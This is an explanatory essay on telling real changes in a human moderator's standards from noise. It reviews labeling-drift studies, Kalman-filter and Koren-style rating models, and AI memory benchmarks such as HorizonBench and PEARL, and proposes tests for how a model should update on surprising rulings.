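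People using structured labeling revised their labels more often and labeled more consistently, and they preferred it to the ordinary method. Some of the extra consistency is mechanical, because moving the lion group relabels every lion at once. The consistency leaves fewer contradictory labels in the training data, but it doesn't prove that people reached a better concept. An editor who had kept scars and limps in one group could have corrected comments 31 and 90 with a single move.

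In *Revolt*, Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) applied a similar idea to crowd workers. They grouped related ambiguous items so that someone could decide their labels afterwards. They warn that screening out poor workers doesn't help when the guidelines are unclear, because honest workers will interpret them differently.

People can revise old labels without taking longer overall. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment with CueFlik, a tool for training an image classifier by example. People who could undo actions, remove labels and return to earlier versions trained better models in the same amount of time. One participant compared working without these features to typing without a backspace key.

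### Criteria drift in grading AI output

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports the same effect in people grading the output of language models. Nine practitioners used EvalGen, a tool that builds automatic checks from a person's written criteria and grades, to judge how well a model had extracted the names of things from tweets. They needed criteria before they could grade, but they found out what their criteria were by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

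Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any output containing an item that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

Someone who stops applying a strict rule while judging a model's output may have realised that the rule was pointless, or may have lowered their standard because the model kept missing it. Showing them a better model's output would help to tell which, since someone who had merely given up on the rule might return to it. Amershi and colleagues describe music students who trained software to recognise gestures and sometimes changed their goals to suit what it could learn.

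One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with their earlier grades. The editor did much the same with the burn scar. High self-agreement can therefore hide a change of standard, and rewarding a newspaper's editors for consistency will make this more likely.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the criteria depended on which outputs people had seen. They compare the process to a teacher changing a marking scheme halfway through a pile of papers and going back to regrade the earlier ones. Their sessions were short and nobody graded the same outputs again weeks later, so we don't know how many of the new criteria would have lasted.

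In *Agile Deliberation*, Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) designed a system around this process after interviewing five content moderation experts. It shows people borderline images that test one aspect of a concept at a time. Someone defining "healthy food" might see salads with more and more creamy dressing. The person labels the images and explains any disagreement with the classifier. The system then drafts several new definitions and keeps the one that best fits all the labels so far.

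In 18 sessions of 90 minutes each, the resulting classifiers scored 7.5% higher on F1 than ones based on an automatic breakdown of the concept, and over 3% higher than ones based on a definition people refined by hand. Participants also said they understood their own concept better.

The last step of this method can keep the system from adopting a new standard, because the labels include those the person gave before refining the concept. Suppose the editor allowed 30 jokes about scars before drawing the distinction and has rejected 20 since. A definition that bans such jokes matches 20 of these 50 labels, while one that allows them matches 30. The system may therefore favour the outdated definition until somebody corrects the old labels.

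### What changes over a long project

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* followed 25 people who looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the rest were teachers, parents and adolescents. Each person labeled 30 dialogues, spent two weeks on another 174 or 175, and then labeled the first 30 again from scratch.

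On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, self-agreement averaged 0.44 overall, 0.51 for the experts and 0.39 for the others. These figures aren't comparable with the percentages in earlier sections. The researchers point out that perfect self-agreement would have ruled out any gain in competence, but low self-agreement doesn't prove that people learned. The experts contradicted themselves less than the others and showed more signs of improvement, such as noticing more of the possible consequences of giving in to the influence.

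The number of techniques people marked barely changed (1,821 in the first round and 1,816 in the second), so they hadn't simply become quicker to see manipulation. On average, they kept 65% of their labels for each technique. The most common substitutions replaced a broad technique with a more specific one. For example, "liking" became "labeling", the name of another influence technique, 15 times, and "gratitude" became "give to take" 10 times. The researchers see this as refinement, but the three most common substitutions account for only 36 of roughly 640 dropped labels, so most of the changes could be noise.

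Language models given 30 second-round dialogues as examples predicted the labels from the middle of the project slightly better than models given the first-round versions (0.536 against 0.521, where 1 is a perfect match). This may mean the second-round labels were better. But the organisers held a question-and-answer session after the first round, so the middle and second-round labels may match better because people gave both after the same advice.

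Agreement between people rose only from 0.319 to 0.327, which could easily be chance. It should have risen more if most of the changes had come from that advice, from copying, or from learning the official definitions. So people may have refined the categories in different ways, or much of the change may have been noise. They also reported a heavier workload in the second round, so tiredness could have contributed.

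### Agreeing with a colleague more than with oneself

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), three annotators scored 1,000 texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). Four months later, two of them scored 250 of the texts again. Their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but only at 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores. It looks as if both had moved to a new, shared standard.

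The choice of texts probably explains much of this. The researchers picked 220 of the 250 because one annotator's score differed from the average of the other two by more than 50 points. Some of those gaps arose by chance, so they would tend not to recur.

Imagine two moderators who have identical views and each flip their answer 15% of the time. If we ask both again about only the comments on which they disagreed, they will agree with each other 74.5% of the time, even though neither has changed their mind. Each will repeat their own earlier answer only half the time, because one of the two had flipped on each of these comments. The two Estonian annotators' new correlation is also close to their first-round correlation of 0.63 on all 1,000 texts.

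A newspaper that retests only its most disputed comments will see the same illusion. It should also retest a random sample, larger than the 30 less disputed texts in the Estonian study.

### Signs of a refined standard

Suppose the newspaper takes 80 comments from early in the editor's batch and mixes them into several later sittings, with their history hidden. Twenty of the comments mock features people can't help, and the other 60 mock hair, clothes and other things. With a flip rate of 10%, about 18% of the rulings should change by chance.

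| | Features people can't help | Other jokes about looks |
|---|---|---|
| Comments repeated | 20 | 60 |
| Changes expected from flips | about 4 | about 11 |
| Actual changes | 16 | 10 |
| Acceptable to unacceptable | 15 | 5 |
| Unacceptable to acceptable | 1 | 5 |

The changes are concentrated in jokes that share a feature, and nearly all of those changes go in the same direction. Tiredness or a general drift towards strictness should have affected the other jokes too, but those changed about as often as random flips would predict, and equally in both directions. Checking the direction separately for each group matters because a refined standard can be stricter on jokes about scars and more lenient on jokes about haircuts without changing the overall rejection rate.

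A developer who looks hard enough will find some feature that the changes share. If they test 20 irrelevant features and accept any result with a 5% or lower probability of arising by chance, they should expect about one false discovery. A safer method is to look for the feature in half of the repeated comments and test it on the other half.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, offer another way to separate leniency from a new standard, which is to check whether the weight people give to each quality has changed. They had 63 researchers rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, scoring eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and giving an overall score out of 10. One idea appeared in both rounds, and its overall score rose by 0.44 points on average (95% interval −0.12 to 1.01). Seven of the eight quality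 scores also rose slightly, but the weights stayed about the same. If the rise was real, it looks like leniency. For the editor, concept evolution should change the weights, so that whether someone can help a feature matters more than before.

Repeating one item isn't enough to show that one person's standard has changed. In Zhang and colleagues' data, an individual's score had to move by about 4.4 points out of 10 before random error became an unlikely explanation. Averaging over 20 repeated items would reduce that threshold to about 1 point if the errors were independent.

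The editor should also be able to state the change as a rule, though even a sincere rule may be ambiguous. Shankar and colleagues' participants all had a criterion against hashtags in the output, but one wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents an automated scoring tool, argues that a scoring rule must capture both what items with the same score share and what separates them from items with other scores. The editor's rule should therefore explain the rulings that stayed the same as well as those that changed.

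A refined standard should also carry over to comments the editor hasn't seen. The earlier test of the editor's stated reason already checks this. A habit copied from a colleague would carry over too, but an editor who copies a colleague who rejects every joke about looks would start rejecting jokes about haircuts. Hiding colleagues' rulings and the model's predictions during labeling removes much of the opportunity to copy. If a colleague persuaded the editor with a good argument, though, the change would be a considered one.

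### Which old labels to redo

Once the new rule has passed these checks, the editor should rule again on the old comments it covers and leave the rest alone. Suppose the training data contains 5,000 of the editor's old rulings, 200 of them on features people can't help. At the New York Times moderators' pace, the editor could redo those 200 in about two hours. Redoing the other 4,800 would take more than five days, and about 860 labels would change just because people don't always rule the same way twice, without the labels becoming any more accurate.

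If the editor used structured labeling, the 200 comments may already be in a few groups. Otherwise, the developer can have a language model search for them, since a keyword search for words such as "scar" will miss many. The search should include doubtful cases, because the editor will read them anyway. The developer shouldn't reverse the old labels automatically, because the editor may make exceptions that aren't in the written rule.

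The editor should see all 200, including those already marked "unacceptable". Suppose the developer is mistaken and the editor still finds all these jokes acceptable. With a flip rate of 10%, about 20 of the old labels are wrongly "unacceptable". If the editor reviews only the other 180, about 18 more will flip, which nearly doubles the errors and adds false support for the supposed new rule. If the editor reviews all 200, the number of errors stays at about 20.

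It is best to finish the batch before redoing anything. An editor who had gone back at comment 140 would have had to look for jokes about illness again after reading about the wig in comment 260.

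## Updating the model without chasing noise

Relabelling corrects the training data after the editor has confirmed a new standard. But new rulings keep arriving in the meantime, and the developer has to decide how much each should change the model.

### How far one sitting should move the estimate

Suppose the editor now grades comments from 1 (harmless) to 5 (vile), and the newspaper removes anything that averages 3 or more. Each sitting includes five jokes about politicians' looks, and the developer averages their scores. A simple model of what happens over time has two parts:

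- The view drifts: xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + wₜ
- The score is the view plus noise: yₜ = xₜ + nₜ

Here xₜ is the editor's view at sitting t, and yₜ is the average score they give. The drift wₜ has variance q. The noise nₜ, which has variance r, covers mood, slips and wavering.

The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity through noisy measurements, updates the estimate after every sitting:

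new estimate = old estimate + K × (score − old estimate)

K, the gain, is the share of the gap that the estimate closes. It depends on how uncertain the old estimate is. If P is the variance of the old estimate's error, then K = P/(P + r), so a vague estimate moves a lot and a noisy score moves it little. The sitting reduces the error variance to Pr/(P + r), and drift adds q before the next one. After many sittings these two effects balance, and P stops changing:

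P = Pr/(P + r) + q

Rearranging gives P² − qP − qr = 0, so

P = (q + √(q² + 4qr)) / 2.

If the drift variance is 0.01 and the noise variance is 0.25, the view typically moves by a tenth of a point between sittings, and a sitting's average typically differs from the view by half a point. P is then about 0.055, and K is 0.055/0.305, or about 18%. The latest sitting gets 18% of the weight in the estimate, the one before it 15%, the one before that 12%, and so on.

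If the developer wrongly puts the noise variance at 0.05 instead of 0.25, the gain doubles to about 36%. This is easy to do when measuring noise by repeating comments within a sitting. Suppose mood contributes 0.20 of the variance, and slips and close calls contribute the other 0.05. The developer will measure only the 0.05, because both answers share the same mood.

The next table compares the two gains with a model that copies the latest sitting. The jokes usually score 2.3, and on Tuesday they average 4.3.

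| | Gain of 18% | Gain of 36% | Copying the latest sitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate after Tuesday | 2.66 | 3.02 | 4.30 |
| Sittings at 4.3 before the model removes the jokes | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Typical error while the view only drifts | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If the gain is too high, one angry evening is enough to make the model remove these jokes. Setting the noise to 0.25 when it is really 0.05 causes the opposite problem. The model treats a reliable editor as moody and takes three sittings to adopt a change it should have adopted after one.

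A high gain can be correct if the developer first estimates the evening's session effect from the editor's other rulings and subtracts it. This removes most of the effect of mood and leaves noise close to 0.05, so a gain of about a third is correct. Recording the editor's mood and mixing old comments into each sitting therefore lets the model learn faster as well as more safely.

The developer should also update once per sitting, not once per answer. If the 18% gain were applied separately to each of the five scores the editor gave while angry on Tuesday, the estimate would move 63% of the way to their average, as if the editor had been equally harsh on five different days.

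The two variances, q and r, can be estimated from the editor's record. The mean squared difference between scores from neighbouring sittings should be q + 2r, and here it is 0.51. For sittings 50 apart it should be 50q + 2r, and here it is 1.00. Subtracting gives 49q = 0.49, so q is 0.01 and r is 0.25. The jokes have to be similarly harsh throughout, or differences between them will look like noise.

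### Fitting a mood without carrying it forward

The filter treats a mood as noise to average away. A recommender system built for Netflix, which at the time recommended films on DVD, instead gave each day's mood a term of its own. Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, worked with more than 100 million dated ratings of 17,770 films by about half a million customers. His basic formula for the rating that user u gives film i on day t is

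rating = μ + bᵢ(t) + bᵤ + αᵤ·devᵤ(t) + bᵤₜ.

The overall average is μ, and bᵢ(t) is how far the film is rated above or below it in a given ten-week period. The other three terms describe the user. The first, bᵤ, is how generous they usually are. The second, αᵤ·devᵤ(t), is a slow drift in their generosity, where devᵤ(t) grows with the distance between day t and the average date of their ratings. The last, bᵤₜ, applies only to day t.

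In Koren's example, the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average, and Joe, a critical user, rates films 0.3 below average, so the model predicts that he will give *Titanic* 3.9 stars. Suppose that one Saturday Joe rates everything 0.6 higher than usual. The model's term for that day absorbs most of the 0.6, and the prediction for Sunday stays at 3.9.

Koren tested the formula on ratings each user gave after those in the training data. He measured the root mean squared error, which is roughly the typical miss in stars, with large misses counting extra. Without terms for users' changes over time, the error was 0.9771. The drift term reduced it to 0.9731, and the day terms then reduced it further to 0.9605, an improvement about three times as large. Both gains are small, but the formula ignores which kinds of film a person likes, and the $1 million Netflix Prize was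 for reducing the company's own error of 0.9514 by 10%.

Day terms improve predictions even though nobody can know the mood of a future day. The later journal version of *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* explains that the system sets the day term to zero for any new date. Day terms help because they account for past moods, which lets the lasting terms fit the person's usual behaviour better. Koren also tried a flexible curve in place of the drift term. Without day terms, the curve predicted better than the simple version (0.9714 against 0.9731), but with day terms in both models the difference almost vanished (0.9603 against 0.9605). Much of what had looked like a complicated change in people's standards was probably a series of unusual days.

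Those days didn't all reflect the rater's mood. Koren notes that ratings given together may influence each other, and that several members of a household may share an account. A newspaper should check whether colleagues work under the editor's login, since their choices would look like the effect of a very strong mood.

Other researchers had noticed that ratings changed over time but had struggled to use these changes, according to Communications of the ACM. A common approach was to give older ratings less weight. Koren tried reducing the weight at various rates, and predictions were best with no reduction. This is because many old preferences persist, and because old ratings still show which films go together, even for people whose tastes have changed.

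The Kalman filter gives old scores less and less weight because it tracks one number that moves, and old scores are worse evidence of where that number is now. A model of the editor also has to learn what makes one joke crueller than another, and five-year-old rulings may still be good evidence of that. So the developer should let the editor's threshold move but keep the old rulings in the training data, unless the editor has changed their mind about those particular comments.

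Koren's method treats a lasting change on the most recent day as a mood. If the editor adopts a new standard on Tuesday, Tuesday's term absorbs it, and on Wednesday the model returns to the old standard. The lasting terms can change only after further sittings.

### When a smooth model beats the last answer, and when it doesn't

A model can predict an editor's next answer better than the editor's latest answer does, because the latest answer contains that day's noise as well as the editor's view, and the noise won't be the same next time. With the variances above, copying the latest sitting gives a root-mean-square error of 0.71 points, while the filter gives 0.55. Even a perfect model would have an error of 0.50, because nobody can predict the next sitting's noise.

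The psychologist Lewis Goldberg found a similar effect in a 1970 study of clinical judgment. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had read the personality-test profiles of 861 patients and judged whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the test scores to each psychologist's judgments, without using the real diagnoses. The models matched the diagnoses better than most of the psychologists did, although the average correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.31. Each psychologist weighted the scores unevenly from case to case, and the model removed that inconsistency. Later meta-analyses covering many other kinds of judgment also found that models of judges were on average somewhat more accurate than the judges.

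Goldberg could compare both the clinicians and the models of them with a diagnosis, but there is no outside record of whether a joke is acceptable to this editor. The nearest equivalent is the ruling the editor stands by after a proper review. Goldberg's result therefore supports smoothing out the editor's inconsistency, but gives no reason to overrule an editor who has reread the comment and still disagrees with the model.

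A weighted sum also discards exceptions that the judge made for a good reason. Similarly, a model that smooths over time initially discards part of a real change of mind. If the editor's view moves from 2.3 to 4.3 in one step, the 18% filter is still 1.6 points too low after the first sitting and 0.9 points too low after the fourth. For the first seven sittings after the change, the latest sitting alone is on average closer to the editor's view than the filter is. The filter is the best linear method for a view that drifts as described, but that result doesn't cover sudden changes.

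It is better to fix this by raising the gain only where there is evidence of a revision, because raising it for everything would make the estimate follow every mood. If the editor confirms the new standard, for example, the developer can set P, the uncertainty of the estimate, to 1 for jokes about looks and leave it alone for everything else. The gain for these jokes jumps to 80% at the next sitting, then falls to 46%, 33% and eventually back to 18%. If the developer does this after the first sitting at 4.3, when the estimate is 2.66, a second sitting at 4.3 brings the estimate to about 4.0.

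### AI systems that don't notice a change

Many AI assistants have no explicit update rule. They give a language model the user's past conversations, or notes on them, and rely on the model to infer what the user wants now.

HorizonBench, the test by Li and colleagues described in the first section, shows how badly this can go. One simulated user, a restaurant owner, at first likes encouragement in the form of stories, but after several life events she prefers step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks for a "confidence jolt". One of the possible replies begins with an inspiring scene, which fits her old preference. A program generated the users, their life events and every change of preference. Each event had a 15% chance of changing a user's preferences, and each change affected two to five related preferences at once.

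The models did no better when Li and colleagues took 200 questions and kept only the conversations that mattered. The full histories averaged about 163,000 tokens (the pieces of words that language models read), and the shortened ones were typically about 5,300. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0% with the shortened histories and 28.5% with the full ones, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 58.0% and 63.5%. Finding the right conversations was therefore not the main problem. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the new preference, the scores rose to 49% and 69%.

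People could usually infer the user's new preference from the old one and what the user had said about the event. The majority of three annotators chose the intended preference for 87% of 60 questions. Their task was easier than the models' because they chose between short descriptions of preferences rather than full replies. Still, the result makes it unlikely that most of the questions had no reasonable answer.

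Keyword search and note-taking didn't help. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for only 18.5% of questions, slightly less often than picking at random. Someone who mentions a new job rarely says at the same time how they now like to receive advice, so the keywords don't match. When the two models wrote their own notes, with instructions to record any changed preference, their scores fell to 21.5% and 42.0%.

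The models also did poorly on preferences that hadn't changed, so change doesn't explain all of the low scores. Across the 25 models in the main test, average accuracy was 25.1% on changed preferences and 27.9% on unchanged ones. The strongest evidence that models have a specific problem with change is the effect of the added sentence.

In the newspaper's case, a model that has the letters from readers with disfigurements may not work out that the editor now rejects jokes about birthmarks. The developer should add that rule in the editor's words, once the editor has confirmed it and it has predicted rulings on new comments.

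The survey of 160 real people that accompanies HorizonBench could also help to set the prior chance of a change. The share of events followed by a change depends heavily on how far ratings must move to count. Between two and five of the six related ratings moved by at least one point after 70% of events. That share fell to 46% for moves of at least two points, 17.5% for at least three and 7% for at least four. These figures exclude events after which all six ratings moved that far. Li and colleagues left out planned events that people had delayed or cancelled. Those events would make a useful comparison group, because ratings that moved just as much without the event would suggest noise. About 87% of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training, so the rates may not hold for other people.

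### Interests that grow, fade or expire

*PersonaMem-v3* is closer to real behaviour because it draws its users' preferences from over a million likes, skips and other actions on social media. It sorts changes in a user's interests into four kinds. Among 1,554 interests with a sustained record, 77% were reinforced (the user kept returning to them), 13% were fading, 8% were emerging and 1% were brief bursts.

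These figures are a poor basis for the newspaper's expectations. Brief interests are rare in the sample largely because it includes only sustained records. To protect privacy, each simulated user in the underlying dataset is drawn from the pooled histories of about ten similar people, so an interest that seems to emerge may belong to a different person. A language model wrote the users' conversations and personal details. The data also cover only 30 days, which is too short to show whether a new interest lasts.

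The test's rule for what counts as a preference is still useful. An explicit action such as a like counts as one point, and an implicit one such as watching most of a video counts as half a point. A long-term preference needs 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit, but a short-term one needs only 3. A single skipped post is not evidence, since the user may have been in a hurry, but many similar skips within a short time count as a dislike.

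The developers chose these numbers by trial and error, but the principle behind them is sound. A temporary preference has to take effect on little evidence, or it will be over before the system detects it. Because it takes effect so easily, it also needs an end date. An editor who is stricter during an election campaign might need a temporary preference of this kind. The developer would ask when the stricter standard should end and put the date in the model's instructions.

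Systems often fail to let such preferences expire. Even the best system in this test relied on an expired preference in about a quarter of cases. Mem0, a commercial memory tool that stores short facts and retrieves those closest to the question, did so in 51.4% of cases. Agents that could search the full history relied on expired preferences in 37–40%. A stored fact about planning a cruise still matches a question about holidays after the cruise is over. The search can't identify the fact as out of date unless the system stored an end date or later evidence against it.

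### Forgetting only what has changed

When the editor changes their mind about birthmarks, their earlier rulings on spam and threats are as good as before. A developer who retrains the model on only the last three months of rulings discards the older spam and threat rulings along with the outdated ones on birthmarks.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, propose a more selective method for systems that repeatedly choose something for a user and see only the user's rating of that choice. Such a system has to balance choosing what it predicts the user will like best against trying other options to learn more. PEARL's main steps are:

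1. Predict the user's rating of each option, and estimate how uncertain each prediction is.
2. Add a bonus for uncertainty to each predicted rating, and choose the option with the highest total. The bonus is larger for users whose ratings the system has recently predicted badly.
3. Compare the user's actual rating with the prediction. If the error is larger than that user's recent average, raise the uncertainty for options that resemble this one, in proportion to the squared error.
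4. Leave the uncertainty about unrelated options as it was.

In the editor's case, a surprising ruling on a birthmark joke would make the model less sure about similar jokes but not about spam. This step only makes the system try more options in the doubtful area, without changing the model's predictions. For the newspaper, that would mean sending the editor more of those jokes. The predictions do change when the system periodically retrains them on recent ratings.

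The main test used ratings from 1,500 people, who had scored answers by 21 language models from 1 to 100. To simulate changes of taste, the researchers inverted all the ratings of some of the users, so that their favourite answers became their least favourite. These are the average rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, after they did this to half the users:

| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 |
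| Same method without selective forgetting | 0.616 |
| Always choosing the best prediction, with retraining | 0.601 |
| Discounting all past evidence by 1% at each step | 0.581 |
| Best version that used only recent evidence | 0.560 |
| Choosing at random | 0.542 |
| No retraining after the change | 0.541 |

Forgetting everything at the same rate did worse than using no special method for forgetting, which fits Koren's finding about old ratings. When nobody's taste changed, PEARL's extra caution barely lowered its score compared with always choosing the best prediction (0.681 against 0.684). Selective forgetting added little when only a quarter of the users changed (0.651 against 0.649).

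The paper's motivating example is someone who starts to prefer longer answers but cares as much as ever about accuracy. The test includes no such person. Some users kept all their preferences, and the others reversed every preference at once. The results therefore support selective forgetting between users more than within one person's views, and the newspaper needs the latter.

The test also didn't simulate moods or slips. One surprising rating is enough to trigger the method, which triggered in about 40% of interactions. That rate is tolerable when a trigger only causes a little extra exploration, but it would be far too high if each trigger made the model adopt a new rule.

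### Follow, hold, ask or ignore

The filter can handle slow drift on its own, but a person should decide what to do about larger surprises. Comparing each sitting's average with what the filter expected is a simple way to find them. With the variances above, the typical miss is 0.55 points, so a gap of more than 1.1 points should occur by chance in about 5% of sittings. If the editor works three times a week and the newspaper tracks 20 kinds of comment, that means about three false alarms a week, which is too many. A limit of 1.7 points, or three typical misses, reduces this to about one every six weeks. Tuesday's gap of 2.0 points exceeds both limits.

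The developer should first check whether the question has changed. If the joke was for the schools edition, the model needs to know that, and the editor's ordinary standard can stay as it is. Otherwise the developer corrects for the session effect, works out the probability that the view has changed, as in the section on whether a change lasts, and chooses one of four actions:

| Action | Trigger | What happens to the model |
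|---|---|---|
| Ignore | The editor takes the ruling back, or the chance of a change is below 15% | It keeps the old standard |
| Hold as tentative | The chance is 15% or more, but the editor is tired or upset, or such comments are too rare to justify a question | It keeps the old standard but sends similar comments to a person |
| Ask | The chance is 15% or more, the editor is rested, and an answer would prevent enough mistakes to be worth the time | As above, until the editor answers |
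| Follow | The chance is above the threshold set by the two harms, the editor stands by the new ruling, and their reason has predicted rulings on new comments | It adopts the new standard for the comments the reason covers |

The 15% limit would change if the editor's answers were not right 85% of the time, or if the two mistakes were not equally harmful, as the earlier example assumed. In that example, asking whether the standard had changed was also pointless when the probability was above 85%. The editor should still give a reason even then, because a high probability shows only that the new rulings will last. Those rulings could come from a habit, and even if they don't, the developer needs to know which comments the new standard covers.

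The editor has always allowed these jokes, with a flip rate of 15% and a 5% prior chance of having changed their mind. The first "unacceptable" raises that chance to 23%. The editor is upset that evening, so the developer treats the ruling as tentative. If the editor rules "acceptable" at the next sitting, the chance falls back to 5% and the developer ignores the first ruling. If they rule "unacceptable" again, the chance rises to 63% and the developer asks them about it. The editor explains that people can't help having a birthmark. Once that reason has predicted their rulings on new jokes, the model starts rejecting jokes about birthmarks and scars but still allows jokes about haircuts.

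"Ignore" and "hold" both leave the ruling on file, since it may be the first sign of a later change. If no similar comment arrives within a month or so, the developer can add a few from the archive to the queue so that a tentative ruling doesn't stay tentative forever. The newspaper's published rules apply throughout. If the editor begins to allow comments that the rules ban, the editor and the newspaper have to settle that before the developer updates the model to match.

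The full procedure is for models that act on other people without anyone checking. A music player can simply follow the listener's latest choice.

### Testing the update rule

Overall accuracy is a poor test of an update rule. Most comments involve no change of mind, so a model that never updated could still match nearly all of the editor's rulings. The newspaper needs a separate test set with two kinds of case, both with known correct responses for the model.

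The first kind is real revisions, in which the editor reversed a ruling, kept to the new one over several sittings and endorsed it on review. These should include changes that began on a bad evening, since those are the hardest to recognise.

The second kind is noise, which includes slips the editor took back, close calls the editor decided differently on different occasions, and evenings when the editor was harsher than usual but back to normal a week later. The developer can add artificial cases by reversing random rulings or raising every score in a sitting by a point. Artificial noise is easier to detect than real noise, so the developer should keep the results for the two separate.

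The model's input for each case should stop at the day of the decision, and the correct answer should come from what the editor did afterwards. Otherwise, the test would reward the model for using evidence it wouldn't have had at the time. If possible, someone other than the developer of the update rule should choose the cases, because the developer may pick only the kinds of revision the rule was designed to find.

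The newspaper should then report two error rates:

- The missed-revision rate is the share of real revisions that the model hasn't adopted by a fixed deadline, such as three sittings after the first new ruling.
- The false-update rate is the share of noise cases after which the model changes how it handles other comments.

Reporting only one of them is misleading. A model that copies every new ruling misses no revisions, and one that never changes makes no false updates. We can work out both rates for some simple rules if the flip rate is 15% and rulings in different sittings are independent. Each rule starts from one surprising ruling:

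| Rule | Missed revisions | False updates |
|---|---|---|
| Follow at once | 0% | 100% |
| Follow if the next sitting repeats it | 15% | 15% |
| Follow if the next two sittings both repeat it | 28% | 2% |
| Follow if at least two of the next three repeat it | 6% | 6% |
| Never follow | 100% | 0% |

Waiting for two of three sittings gives lower error rates on both measures than waiting for one. But it can leave the old standard in place for up to two more sittings, so the newspaper should also report how many comments the model handled wrongly during the delay. It should also count the questions put to the editor, because a system could make both error rates look excellent by asking about everything.

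The share of updates that are right also depends on how common real revisions are. The memory system in the CAPTURE study, described in the first section, followed 83.5% of genuine changes and 8.9% of false ones. Out of 100 surprising rulings of which 23 were real revisions, a system with those rates would follow about 19 real ones and 7 false ones. If only 5 of the 100 were real, it would follow about 4 real ones and 8 false ones, so most of its updates would be wrong. A test set with equal numbers of revisions and noise cases can measure the two rates, but to predict how often the model's updates will be right, the newspaper has to weight those rates by the mix of revisions and noise in its own queue.

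The test set also needs to be large. If the model makes no false updates in 50 noise cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Lowering that limit to 1.5% takes about 200 cases with no false updates. Noise cases are easy to collect, because every blind repeat test produces some. Real revisions by a single editor are rare, so gathering even 20 may take years. Until then, the newspaper could pool revisions from several editors to compare update rules, and use this editor's own record to set the flip rate and the gain.
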